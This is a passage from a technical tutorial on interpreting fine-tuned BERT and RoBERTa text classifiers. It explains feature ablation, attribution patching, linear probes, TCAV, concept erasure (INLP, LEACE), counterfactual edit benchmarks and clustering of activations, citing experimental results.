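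Completeness doesn't determine a single correct division, either. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each feature's effect on the output over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Here they would be 0.599 and 0.396, which also total 0.995. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a case where the two methods differ more. The output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", though they prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable variables equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in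 advance.

For features of the final [CLS] vector, there is little reason to approximate the effect of removing one, because rerunning the head takes only two small matrix multiplications. Another option is to fit the dictionary to the vector after the tanh, just before the final matrix. The margin then splits exactly again, though the features come from a point even closer to the label.

### Removing a feature from an earlier layer

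In a middle layer, a feature can be active at several tokens. Each token $t$ has its own activation $a_{j,t}$ and its own error. Removing feature $j$ from layer 7 of a 12-layer classifier takes four steps:

1. Run the text through the first seven layers and store the activations.
2. Subtract $a_{j,t}\,d_j$ from the vector of every token where the feature is active. Leave the other features and the error alone.
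3. Run the remaining five layers and the head.
4. Subtract the new margin from the original one. The result is the feature's contribution.

The feature no longer has a fixed effect per unit, like $w\cdot d_j$. Attention may carry it from "superb" to [CLS], or it may change how much attention other tokens receive. Later feed-forward layers can combine it with other features. The same amount of praise may therefore have a large effect in one review and none in another.

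Normalisation adds a further complication because it rescales the whole vector, so removing one feature changes the strength of the others. As a simplified example, suppose a vector contains praise at strength 3 and a plot complaint at strength 4, at right angles, and normalisation scales the vector to length 1. The strengths become 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the praise before normalising, the complaint becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8, so the measured effect of the praise also includes the effect of strengthening the complaint. In a vector of 768 numbers, one feature usually accounts for less of the total length, so the distortion should be milder.

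This procedure is practical for a single prediction. A sparse autoencoder with 8 active features per token, like the one Kerrigan and colleagues trained, can activate at most 800 different features in a review of 100 tokens. The procedure therefore needs at most 800 runs through the last five layers, and a graphics card can process many of them at once. Gradients become useful for large datasets, where repeating the procedure for every text takes much longer.

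### Estimating removals with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing a feature from $a_{j,t}$ to some other value $a'_{j,t}$ without making the change:

$$\Delta m_j \approx \sum_t \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{j,t}}\,\big(a'_{j,t} - a_{j,t}\big)$$

If the new value is zero, the predicted drop in the margin is gradient times activation, summed over the tokens. One forward pass and one backward pass score every feature in the layer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a convenient way to do this with a sparse autoencoder. It replaces the activation $h$ with

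$$\tilde h = h + \hat h - \mathrm{sg}(\hat h)$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The two reconstructions cancel in the forward pass, so the prediction is unchanged, but the gradients still reach the features.

Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, but too low in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the old and new values improved the estimates considerably. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports much weaker agreement for connections between a model's components, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. The method is more reliable for some parts of a network than others, and neither study tested a fine-tuned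 BERT classifier.

Attention is one known source of error. If a token already receives nearly all the attention, a tiny change to the vectors hardly affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing a feature completely might redirect the attention. *AtP* (2024) reduces the number of missed effects by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation as another source of error. If a feature raises the margin by one route and lowers it by another, small errors in two large estimates can exceed the difference between them.

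*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Small, an older generative model, did not make attribution patching more accurate. This makes it less likely that normalisation, another plausible source of the error, causes most of it.

Integrated gradients can follow either of two paths in a hidden layer. Marks and colleagues moved the layer's activations along a straight line. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead moved the input along a straight line and measured how much of the change in the output passed through each hidden unit, which they called conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along the path that the hidden activations take as the input changes. Both versions satisfy completeness,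 but they can give different scores because the paths differ.

Conductance also needs a baseline input, and one that looks empty may not be neutral. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) tested baselines for MonoBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. On 1,000 examples, the probability of "relevant" minus that of "not relevant" averaged about 1 for the original inputs. Replacing every token's embedding with zeros left a difference of 0.67, so attributions from that baseline would have accounted for only about a third of the original difference. Replacing every token with the padding token reduced the difference to 0.21, and the paper uses that baseline. Replacing only the query did not change the average difference.

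Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scoring methods by removing individual filters (groups of neurons) from an image classifier and measuring the effects. Those effects had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance, and only 0.07 with activation alone, so a strongly active feature is not necessarily influential. The high correlation for gradient times activation is not enough to justify choosing that method, because, as the researchers acknowledge, removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

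A sensible approach is to use gradients to shortlist features, then remove those features to measure their effect on the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends much the same approach. Removing a few low-scoring features as well would give some idea of what the gradients missed.

A feature's effect can also be traced through the features of every later layer, but the usual gradient calculation assumes that the set of active features stays the same. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that this assumption often fails for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. ("Margin" here means a feature's distance from the cutoff, not a difference between class scores.) In five pairs of neighbouring layers in small generative models, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's set of active features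 in 74–89% of cases.

Recalculating which features pass the cutoff reduced the median error for one pair from 0.739 to 0.121, where an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. But it made predictions of the model's output on a grammar task worse. Anyone explaining a classifier's margin should therefore measure the effect on the margin directly rather than infer it from changes in later features.

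### Copying values from another text

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it has in a different text. For example, the two texts could be "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" and the same sentence ending in "wooden". Copying the praise feature's activation from the "wooden" sentence into the "superb" one, called noising, tests whether the praise was necessary for the original margin. Copying it in the other direction, called denoising, tests whether the praise is sufficient to restore that margin.

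These tests can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive when it contains praise for the acting *or* the directing. Removing one from a review that has both doesn't change the label, but adding one to a review that has neither does. If the classifier requires both, removing either one changes the label, but adding only one to a review that has neither doesn't. Running the test in both directions helps distinguish the two cases.

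The choice of sentence pair determines what the test can detect. If both of our sentences mention the same genre, swapping the genre feature has no effect, even if it adds 0.3 to the margin in each. Matching the genre helps isolate the effect of praise, but a zero result doesn't mean that the genre feature contributed nothing.

### Choosing the replacement value

Without a suitable second text, researchers usually replace the feature's value with zero, its average over the dataset, or its value in a randomly chosen text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects a replacement can have on a model: deletion, which removes information about the text, and spoofing, which inserts false information or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. If we replace the value of a praise feature in a favourable review with its value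 in a hostile one, the classifier loses evidence for "positive" and may also gain evidence for "negative".

To separate these effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that disturbed the model's predictions least. No constant contains any information about the particular text, so they attribute any extra damage from another replacement to spoofing. They tested whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant had only 11.1% as much effect as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as a random value, so most of the effect that the standard methods measured was apparently spoofing.

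Those percentages probably don't apply to sparse features. An output of zero is highly unusual for a whole attention head, but most sparse features are at zero in most texts. For them, the average may be more unusual than zero. If a feature is active in 5% of texts, with a strength of 2, its average is 0.1, which might never occur. Zero is therefore the natural default for sparse features. It has no special meaning for a direction that is always active to some degree, such as one from principal component analysis, so the average or Li and Janson's best constant is safer there.

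Even setting a feature to zero can create an out-of-distribution activation if the zero is inconsistent with the rest of the vector. For example, removing the praise feature from a review while leaving the features that usually occur with it, such as enthusiasm and a recommendation to see the film, produces a combination that few real reviews have. The classifier's response to it may therefore reveal little about how the classifier normally works. A simple check is to reduce the feature in steps, to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its activation. If nearly all of the effect appears in the last step, it may be an artifact, although a real threshold could produce the same pattern. Another useful check is to compare the altered vector with its nearest neighbours among real activations.

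Anyone reporting an ablation result should state the replacement value, the layer, the token positions and whether other features changed at the same time. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) includes all of these among the choices that define an ablation.

### Redundant and interacting features

Removing features one at a time gives too little credit to features that can replace each other. In the generative models that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, when one component was disabled, another sometimes compensated. In one study, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component appeared less than a third as important as it was. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that relatively many units influenced each prediction in a convolutional sentiment classifier, which they interpreted as redundancy. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers may well have similar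 redundancy, since reviewers usually express their opinion more than once.

The remedy is to remove features together as well as separately. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the drops in the margin from removing each feature, and $\Delta_{12}$ the drop from removing both. Then

$$I = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

measures their interaction. With a linear head, $I$ is zero. In the tanh example, applied to that output instead of the margin, it is 0.995 − 0.264, or about 0.73, which shows that the features cover for each other. A negative value means that they depend on each other. If the margin contains the term $2a_1a_2$ and both activations are 1, removing either feature costs 2, but removing both also costs 2, so $I$ is −2. Adding the separate drops would count the same effect twice.

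Testing all pairs of 800 features would take about 320,000 runs, so it is more practical to test only pairs from the shortlist, or to remove whole groups of features with similar descriptions. A group test can show that praise in general affected the prediction even if no single praise feature did.

### Control directions

Deleting any sufficiently large part of a vector may disturb a classifier, so an ablation needs a control, most commonly a random vector of the same length. Yu and colleagues used this control to test their latent concepts. They subtracted the average vector of the most relevant cluster from the final [CLS] vector of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, and report that this flipped 44.0% of the labels, compared with 0.14% for random vectors of the same length.

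This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random vector is a very weak control. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, in magnitude. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the head's weights $w$ would change the margin of a linear head about 14 times as much as a typical random direction. The average vector of a cluster also contains everything its members share, which may include the predicted label and whatever is common to all [CLS] vectors. The experiment therefore rules out general fragility but doesn't show that the particular concept was responsible.

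Matched controls provide a stricter test. A good control for a dictionary feature is another feature that is active in the same text, with similar strength and a similar frequency across the dataset. For a cluster average, the control could be the average of a different cluster with the same predicted label. If removing "praise for the acting" has no more effect than removing other features typical of positive reviews, we can conclude only that positive features mattered.

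Directions trained to change the output need an extra control, which is a comparison with swapping the whole vector between the same two inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that swapping only the values along such a direction can have effects that the whole-vector swap does not. When the attention weights were frozen, the whole-vector swap kept 90% of its effect, but the learned direction's extra effect came largely from changing those weights. If one direction appears to have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it, the intervention has probably produced a state that neither input would produce.

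### Recovery accuracy and label-flip rates

Across a whole dataset, the first thing to check is whether the dictionary preserves the classifier's decisions. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, define recovery accuracy as the share of $N$ texts whose predicted label stays the same when the reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the activation $h$. Writing $y(h)$ for the label the classifier predicts from $h$,

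$$\mathrm{RAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y(\hat h_i) = y(h_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The comparison is with the classifier's own predictions, so reproducing its mistakes counts as success.

High recovery accuracy can be easy to achieve. If a classifier labels 90% of comments "harmless", replacing every activation with the average vector might preserve 90% of the labels. The average vector's score should therefore appear next to the dictionary's.

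The label-flip rate is the share of predictions that change when we remove a feature. Le Bail and colleagues remove it from the reconstruction instead of the original activation, which leaves out the error term and can change the result. In the lukewarm review, the margin is 0.7 with the error term and 0.5 without it. Removing a feature that adds 0.6 to the margin would therefore flip the label of the reconstruction but not the classifier's actual prediction. Keeping the error term is better for explaining the original classifier.

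Le Bail and colleagues also separate global rates from conditional ones. A global rate covers all texts, while a conditional rate covers only those in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 500 of 10,000 texts, or 5%, and removing it flips 200 labels. Its conditional rate is 40%, but its global rate is only 2%. When the replacement value is zero, the two are linked by

$$\text{global rate} = \text{share of texts with the feature} \times \text{conditional rate}$$

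because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. With average or random replacement values the equation can fail, since the procedure then alters texts that lacked the feature.

The conditional and global rates can give opposite rankings. In Le Bail and colleagues' BERT results, features from one older method were active in every text and flipped 2.5% of labels on average. Features from their own method flipped 9.9% of labels when active, but were active in only about 9.5% of texts. This implies a global rate of roughly 1%, assuming that common features aren't much more or less influential than rare ones. The conditional rate is more useful for explaining a prediction in which the feature is active, while the global rate better measures how much the classifier relies on the feature overall.

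Conditional rates are also less certain for rare features. A rate of 40% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points when the feature is active on 500 texts, but about 11 points when it is active on only 20. Ranking rare features by conditional rate will therefore put some at the top by luck.

Like recovery accuracy, both rates miss changes that don't change the predicted class, so they should be reported with the average change in the margin. The change in probability is a poor substitute because, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), it can hide components that work against the predicted answer.

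## Testing whether a named concept influences the classifier

An investigator who wants to know whether the classifier relies on a particular concept, such as negation, gender or food quality in a restaurant review, can learn a direction for it from texts labelled for that concept, without a full feature dictionary. Probes, concept activation vectors and concept erasure all start from such labels. A probe can only show that the concept is present in the activations, while the other two methods try to measure its influence on the prediction.

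### Linear probes

To probe for negation, collect reviews with and without it, run them through the fine-tuned classifier and store one activation vector $h$ per review, such as the [CLS] vector at layer 8. Then keep the classifier's weights fixed and fit

$$P(\text{negation}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h+b)}}$$

The output is a direction $v$ and an accuracy on held-out reviews. The accuracy is hard to interpret without the score from always choosing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe for named-entity labels in BERT was right 93.5% of the time, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. A probe that clearly beats its baseline supports the claim that the concept is present in the model's representations.

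A probe's success in predicting a concept from a classifier's representations doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders on MNLI, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the classes. They then probed the encoders for tense on ordinary sentences. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Chance accuracy was 50%.

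Most of the tense information that the probe detected came from pre-training. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the encoders' pre-trained word vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy on a network trained on all of MNLI fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The rest seems to be a by-product of processing text. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a network even retained whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

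None of these models was a transformer, but the problem is probably worse for BERT. Its pre-training sets all the weights, not just the word vectors, and trains the model to represent almost anything that helps predict a hidden word. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove concepts the task doesn't use, so a probe that finds tense in a sentiment classifier may be detecting information left over from pre-training. Running the same probe on the pre-trained checkpoint shows how much of that information was present before fine-tuning.

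Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, studied how what BERT encodes relates to what it predicts. They fine-tuned BERT ten times, each time to distinguish English sentences by native Italian speakers from those by native speakers of one other language. They then probed for 68 linguistic properties, such as sentence length and the share of each part of speech. For more than half of the properties, the probes' errors differed significantly between sentences BERT classified correctly and those it got wrong, and were mostly smaller for the correct ones. Miaschi and colleagues conclude that the encoded properties help BERT with the task.

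I would not put much weight on this, because the same pattern appeared in the pre-trained checkpoint, which had not learned the task. Some sentences may be easier both to probe and to classify. The correctly classified sentences were also 3 to 9 tokens longer on average, and many of the properties are proportions, which vary more in short sentences. For example, one adjective is 20% of a five-word sentence but 5% of a twenty-word one. Longer sentences could therefore produce smaller errors even if BERT used none of these properties. Miaschi and colleagues checked how well length alone predicts the properties, and it did slightly better on the misclassified sentences. But they measured this with correlations, not squared errors, so the check doesn't rule out length as an explanation.

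### Concept activation vectors

A probe's direction becomes more informative when combined with the classifier's gradient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced this approach for image classifiers, for example to test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras. They called it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For text, it works like this:

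1. Collect examples of the concept and random counterexamples. Some of the image experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the layer's activations. The concept activation vector, $v_C$, is the vector of length 1 at right angles to its decision boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.
3. For each text $x$ in class $k$, calculate the directional derivative of the class score $z_k$:

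$$S_{C,k}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{z_k(h+\epsilon v_C)-z_k(h)}{\epsilon}=\nabla z_k(h)\cdot v_C$$

4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's texts for which this derivative is positive.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

A score of 0.9 indicates that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class score in 90% of the texts. This is evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the concept, which is closer to influence than the concept's presence is. But the step is hypothetical, and even a review that never mentions food has a derivative in the food direction. Like other gradients, this derivative may also differ from the effect of actually removing the concept.

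The TCAV score also ignores the size of the derivative. With a single-matrix head and the final [CLS] vector, the derivative is the same for every text, so the score is 1 whether the derivative is 0.001 or 10. It is better to report the average derivative as well, and in a two-class model to use the margin between the classes instead of one class's score.

Texts also differ in length, which complicates the choice of activations. Marmello (2025), in *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, compared versions of TCAV based on padding, truncation and averaging on two RoBERTa classifiers, one for programming languages and one for attacks in web traffic. Marmello concludes that TCAV and sparse autoencoders highlighted semantically coherent tokens, while word-scoring methods found keywords that could be used to alter predictions. Coherent tokens make an explanation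 more plausible, but if changing the keywords alters the prediction, there is stronger evidence that the keywords influence the classifier.

### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Erasure is ablation for a named concept. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a probe and deletes the direction it used. With a probe direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

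The procedure then trains another probe on the new activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common concept label. It needs labeled texts to find the directions, but the texts whose predictions it tests don't need concept labels. It then measures how much the removal changes the classifier's margin or whether it changes the predicted label. If removing the same number of random directions has a much smaller effect, this suggests that the prediction depended on information linearly associated with the concept.

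Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing and applied it to BERT-base before any fine-tuning. Their measure was how often BERT's final vectors yielded the right word when the words were visible in the input. These are four of their six properties, with accuracies in percent:

| Property | Probe (commonest answer) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right before | After random removal | After INLP |
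|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result alone shows that the effect of erasure can't be inferred from probe accuracy.

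The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because INLP removed nearly the whole vector and removing random directions did almost as much damage. As another check for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations also removed other information.

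When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech at one of the first seven layers, later layers largely rebuilt the information, and probes on those layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. If erasing a concept at layer 7 leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged, the reason may therefore be only that later layers recovered the concept. They also left [CLS] and [SEP] out of their projections. This was reasonable for predicting words, but in a classifier [CLS] usually carries the information to the head, so the erasure should include it.

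### LEACE

INLP often removes many directions because each probe finds only part of the information. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that replaces the repeated training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the difference as one between predictive erasure, which works against trained classifiers, and erasure based on covariance. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the activations, LEACE calculates

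$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Reading from the right, the formula centres the activation and rescales it so that every direction has the same variance ($\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is a generalised inverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$). $P$ picks out the part that varies with the concept, and the formula converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, a yes-or-no concept takes up at most one direction in the rescaled space. If $c$ is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, and $\Sigma$ has an ordinary inverse, the formula simplifies to

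$$h'=h-c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

If the activations have zero mean and unit covariance, this just projects out $c$. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that one method for removing concepts from generative models is this special case.

LEACE changes the activations so that texts with and without the concept have the same average activation. No linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than one that always gives the same answer, a property called linear guardedness. Of all the linear maps (plus a constant) that guarantee this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

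LEACE needs the same labelled data as INLP and supports the same claim, but usually removes less unrelated information. It guarantees only that linear probes cannot recover the concept. The later encoder layers and the tanh in BERT's usual head are nonlinear and might still extract it, so an unchanged prediction does not rule out that the classifier uses the concept.

### When the concept correlates with the label

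None of these methods can distinguish a concept from whatever accompanies it in the labelled examples. In an invented example, a film-review classifier's final [CLS] vector has two coordinates. The sentiment coordinate, $s$, is +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. The negation coordinate, $n$, averages +1 in reviews that contain a negation and −1 in the rest, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The margin for "positive" is $2s$, so $n$ has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

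Half of the labelled reviews contain a negation. Of these, 80% are negative, while 80% of the others are positive. The best possible probe calculates the log odds of negation as

$$2n-1.39\,s$$

The second term is there because sentiment helps predict negation. A negative review is four times as likely to contain a negation as not, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.82, −0.57), and the derivative of the margin along it is −1.14 in every review. The TCAV score for "positive" is therefore 0, which seems to show that the classifier treats negation as a sign of a bad review.

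Choosing the examples so that half the reviews in each group are positive removes the sentiment term, and therefore the false effect. The table compares the two sets of examples. The flip rates are for reviews in the original 80/20 proportions.

| Result | Correlated examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on correlated reviews | 89% | 84% |
| Probe accuracy on balanced reviews | 79% | 84% |
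| Derivative of the margin along the probe direction | −1.14 | 0 |
| Labels flipped by removing the probe direction | 26% | 0% |
| Labels flipped by LEACE | 20% | 0% |

The probe with the wrong direction is more accurate on reviews like those it was trained on, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on such reviews can select the wrong direction. Testing the probe on balanced reviews exposes the problem.

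LEACE can't avoid the damage, because sentiment predicts negation in the correlated examples, and the guarantee requires removing everything that predicts negation. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, but with only these two coordinates it would flip the same 20%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares erasure across the whole dataset with erasure within each task class. Erasing within each class would solve the problem here, since negation is unrelated to sentiment among reviews with the same label.

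TCAV's random counterexamples do not reveal this error. Every new random sample contains fewer negative reviews than the concept examples, so the derivative is negative each time and the effect appears highly significant. A better control is a sham concept, made by drawing two groups of reviews at random without regard to negation, one 80% negative and the other 20% negative. A probe trained to separate these groups can learn only sentiment, and the derivative along its direction is −2. The real concept's derivative of −1.14 is therefore no evidence that negation matters. With real data, many repetitions of the sham are needed to give a range for comparison.

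Balancing should use the human labels, not the classifier's margins. If reviews with and without negations have the same average margin, the difference between their average activations has no component along the weights of a single-matrix head. LEACE would then leave every margin unchanged, even if the classifier used negation. Balancing the labels also has limits, because negative reviews with negations may be harsher or longer than those without.

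### Comparing estimated effects with measured ones

Researchers can measure a concept's effect on a classifier directly if people can rewrite a text so that only that concept changes. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for this purpose. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, changing only one aspect in each edit (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, a worker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or delete any opinion of it. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including both originals and edits. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5 stars and labelled its aspects. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

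The measured effect of an edit is the difference between two vectors of class probabilities, $N(x)$:

$$\Delta=N(x_{\text{edited}})-N(x_{\text{original}})$$

An explanation method has to estimate $\Delta$ without access to the edited text. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects.

Abraham and colleagues tested BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older recurrent network) on two-, three- and five-class sentiment classification, with five training runs each. The training set contained only one text from each group of related edits, so the classifiers could not learn the effects by comparing versions of the same review. In the five-class BERT model, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84 in the human ratings. The same change in service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars but the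 human rating by 0.98, and a faithful explanation of the model should reproduce the 1.42.

These are the errors of some of the methods on that BERT model. Lower is better, and "random" means subtracting one random probability vector from another.

| Method | Direction of effect (cosine distance) | Size of effect | Both (Euclidean distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
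| Regression on aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

A simple baseline beat most of the explanation methods. It finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited text should have, then compares the classifier's outputs for the original review and the matching one, without needing access to the activations. INLP matched the baseline on the direction of the effect but was worse than random on the size. It did less well in other settings, with a direction error of 0.79 for two-class BERT and 1.00 (no better than random) for GPT-2.

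The way Abraham and colleagues set up TCAV partly explains its poor result. They trained each vector to separate reviews that expressed an opinion on the aspect, good or bad, from reviews that did not. The vector for food therefore roughly represented "has an opinion on the food", and it gave the same estimate whether an edit added praise or a complaint. Kim and colleagues also describe relative vectors, which separate two concepts directly. A relative vector that separates praise of the food from complaints about it would be a fairer test.

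An edit changes the input and everything the network calculates from it, while TCAV and INLP use only a few directions in one layer. Their estimates can therefore differ from the measured effect even when the method finds the right direction, because the concept also affects the prediction in other ways, such as through a nonlinear representation.

Where edits are feasible, they are the better way to establish that a concept influences a classifier, and erasure with balanced examples can then help locate the layer. If nobody has written edits, real reviews with the right combination of labels can be used instead, as in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). Edits also need some care, because deleting "not" from "not good" removes the negation but also reverses the opinion. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes the negation and leaves the opinion roughly the same.

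## Finding features by clustering and factorisation

Probes, concept vectors and erasure can only test concepts that somebody has named and labelled. Clustering and factorisation first extract recurring patterns from a layer's activations, and a person or a language model then names them. This can reveal features that nobody thought to test for. But in the late layers of a fine-tuned classifier, activations often differ most by label, so many of the patterns may just represent the labels, for example "positive review" or "negative review".

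### Clusters of words in context

LACOAT (latent concept attribution), the method by Yu and colleagues, explains a prediction with groups of similar training examples. It has four steps, applied to one layer at a time:

1. Run the training texts through the fine-tuned classifier and store a vector for each word in context, as well as each text's [CLS] vector. Sort the vectors into a few hundred clusters (400 for sentiment, 600 for toxicity).
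2. For the text to be explained, calculate integrated gradients at each position, starting from a zero vector. Keep the highest-scoring positions that together make up half of the total score.
3. Assign the vectors at these positions to clusters. A logistic regression model, the mapper, does this after learning to predict a vector's cluster from its coordinates.
4. Give ChatGPT the text and examples from the cluster, and ask what they have in common.

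The clustering begins with every vector in its own cluster and keeps merging pairs. Each merge joins the two clusters, $A$ and $B$, that add the least to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster averages. With $n$ for the number of vectors in a cluster and $\mu$ for their average, the increase is

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Merging two large clusters is penalised more than merging two small ones whose averages are equally far apart. A common meaning can therefore be split among several clusters, while a rare one can be merged into a neighbouring cluster.

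Yu and colleagues traced the explanation of one negative text through the layers of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. At layer 0 the cluster contained comparatives and superlatives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6 it contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it consisted of [CLS] vectors from similar sentences.

When Yu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the predicted label in step 4, it wrote an explanation connecting the text, the cluster and the label whether or not the label was correct.

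### When the clusters repeat the label

To check the clusters, Yu and colleagues counted how many belonged to a single class, meaning that about 90% or more of their members came from training texts with the same label. They also tested the mapper on 10% of the clustered vectors, which they had held out. These are the results for sentiment, in percent:

| Layer | BERT: single-class clusters | BERT: mapper accuracy | RoBERTa: single-class clusters | RoBERTa: mapper accuracy |
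|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 96.4 | 12 | 97.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 93.3 | 35 | 87.4 |
| 9 | 18 | 90.4 | 88 | 75.4 |
| 10 | 39 | 83.1 | 94 | 65.8 |
| 12 | 78 | 68.2 | 95 | 70.8 |

In the last layer, the mapper chose the wrong cluster about 30% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute this to crowding among the clusters, since the right one was in the mapper's top five choices 94% of the time for BERT and 96% for RoBERTa. But if most of the neighbouring clusters have the same label, a wrong choice will usually still look reasonable. A last-layer explanation is therefore much more reliable about the label, such as a positive review, than about a specific feature, such as praise for the acting.

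Another check by Yu and colleagues has a similar weakness. In the last layer, the cluster of the most important position had the same label as the prediction more than 99% of the time, which they take as confirmation that integrated gradients selected the right position. But that position is usually [CLS], which the head uses to calculate the prediction, so its cluster's label would probably match the prediction even if the cluster revealed nothing else about the classifier's reasons.

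Layer 9 is already too late for most purposes in this RoBERTa classifier, while most of BERT's clusters at that layer still mix classes. Counting single-class clusters before choosing a layer is worthwhile, because the number at a given layer varies between models and the count takes only a few lines of code.

### What subtracting a cluster average removes

When Yu and colleagues subtracted the average of the most relevant cluster from RoBERTa's final [CLS] vector, they tested toxicity and language inference (MNLI) as well as sentiment:

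| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels flipped | Flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Language inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

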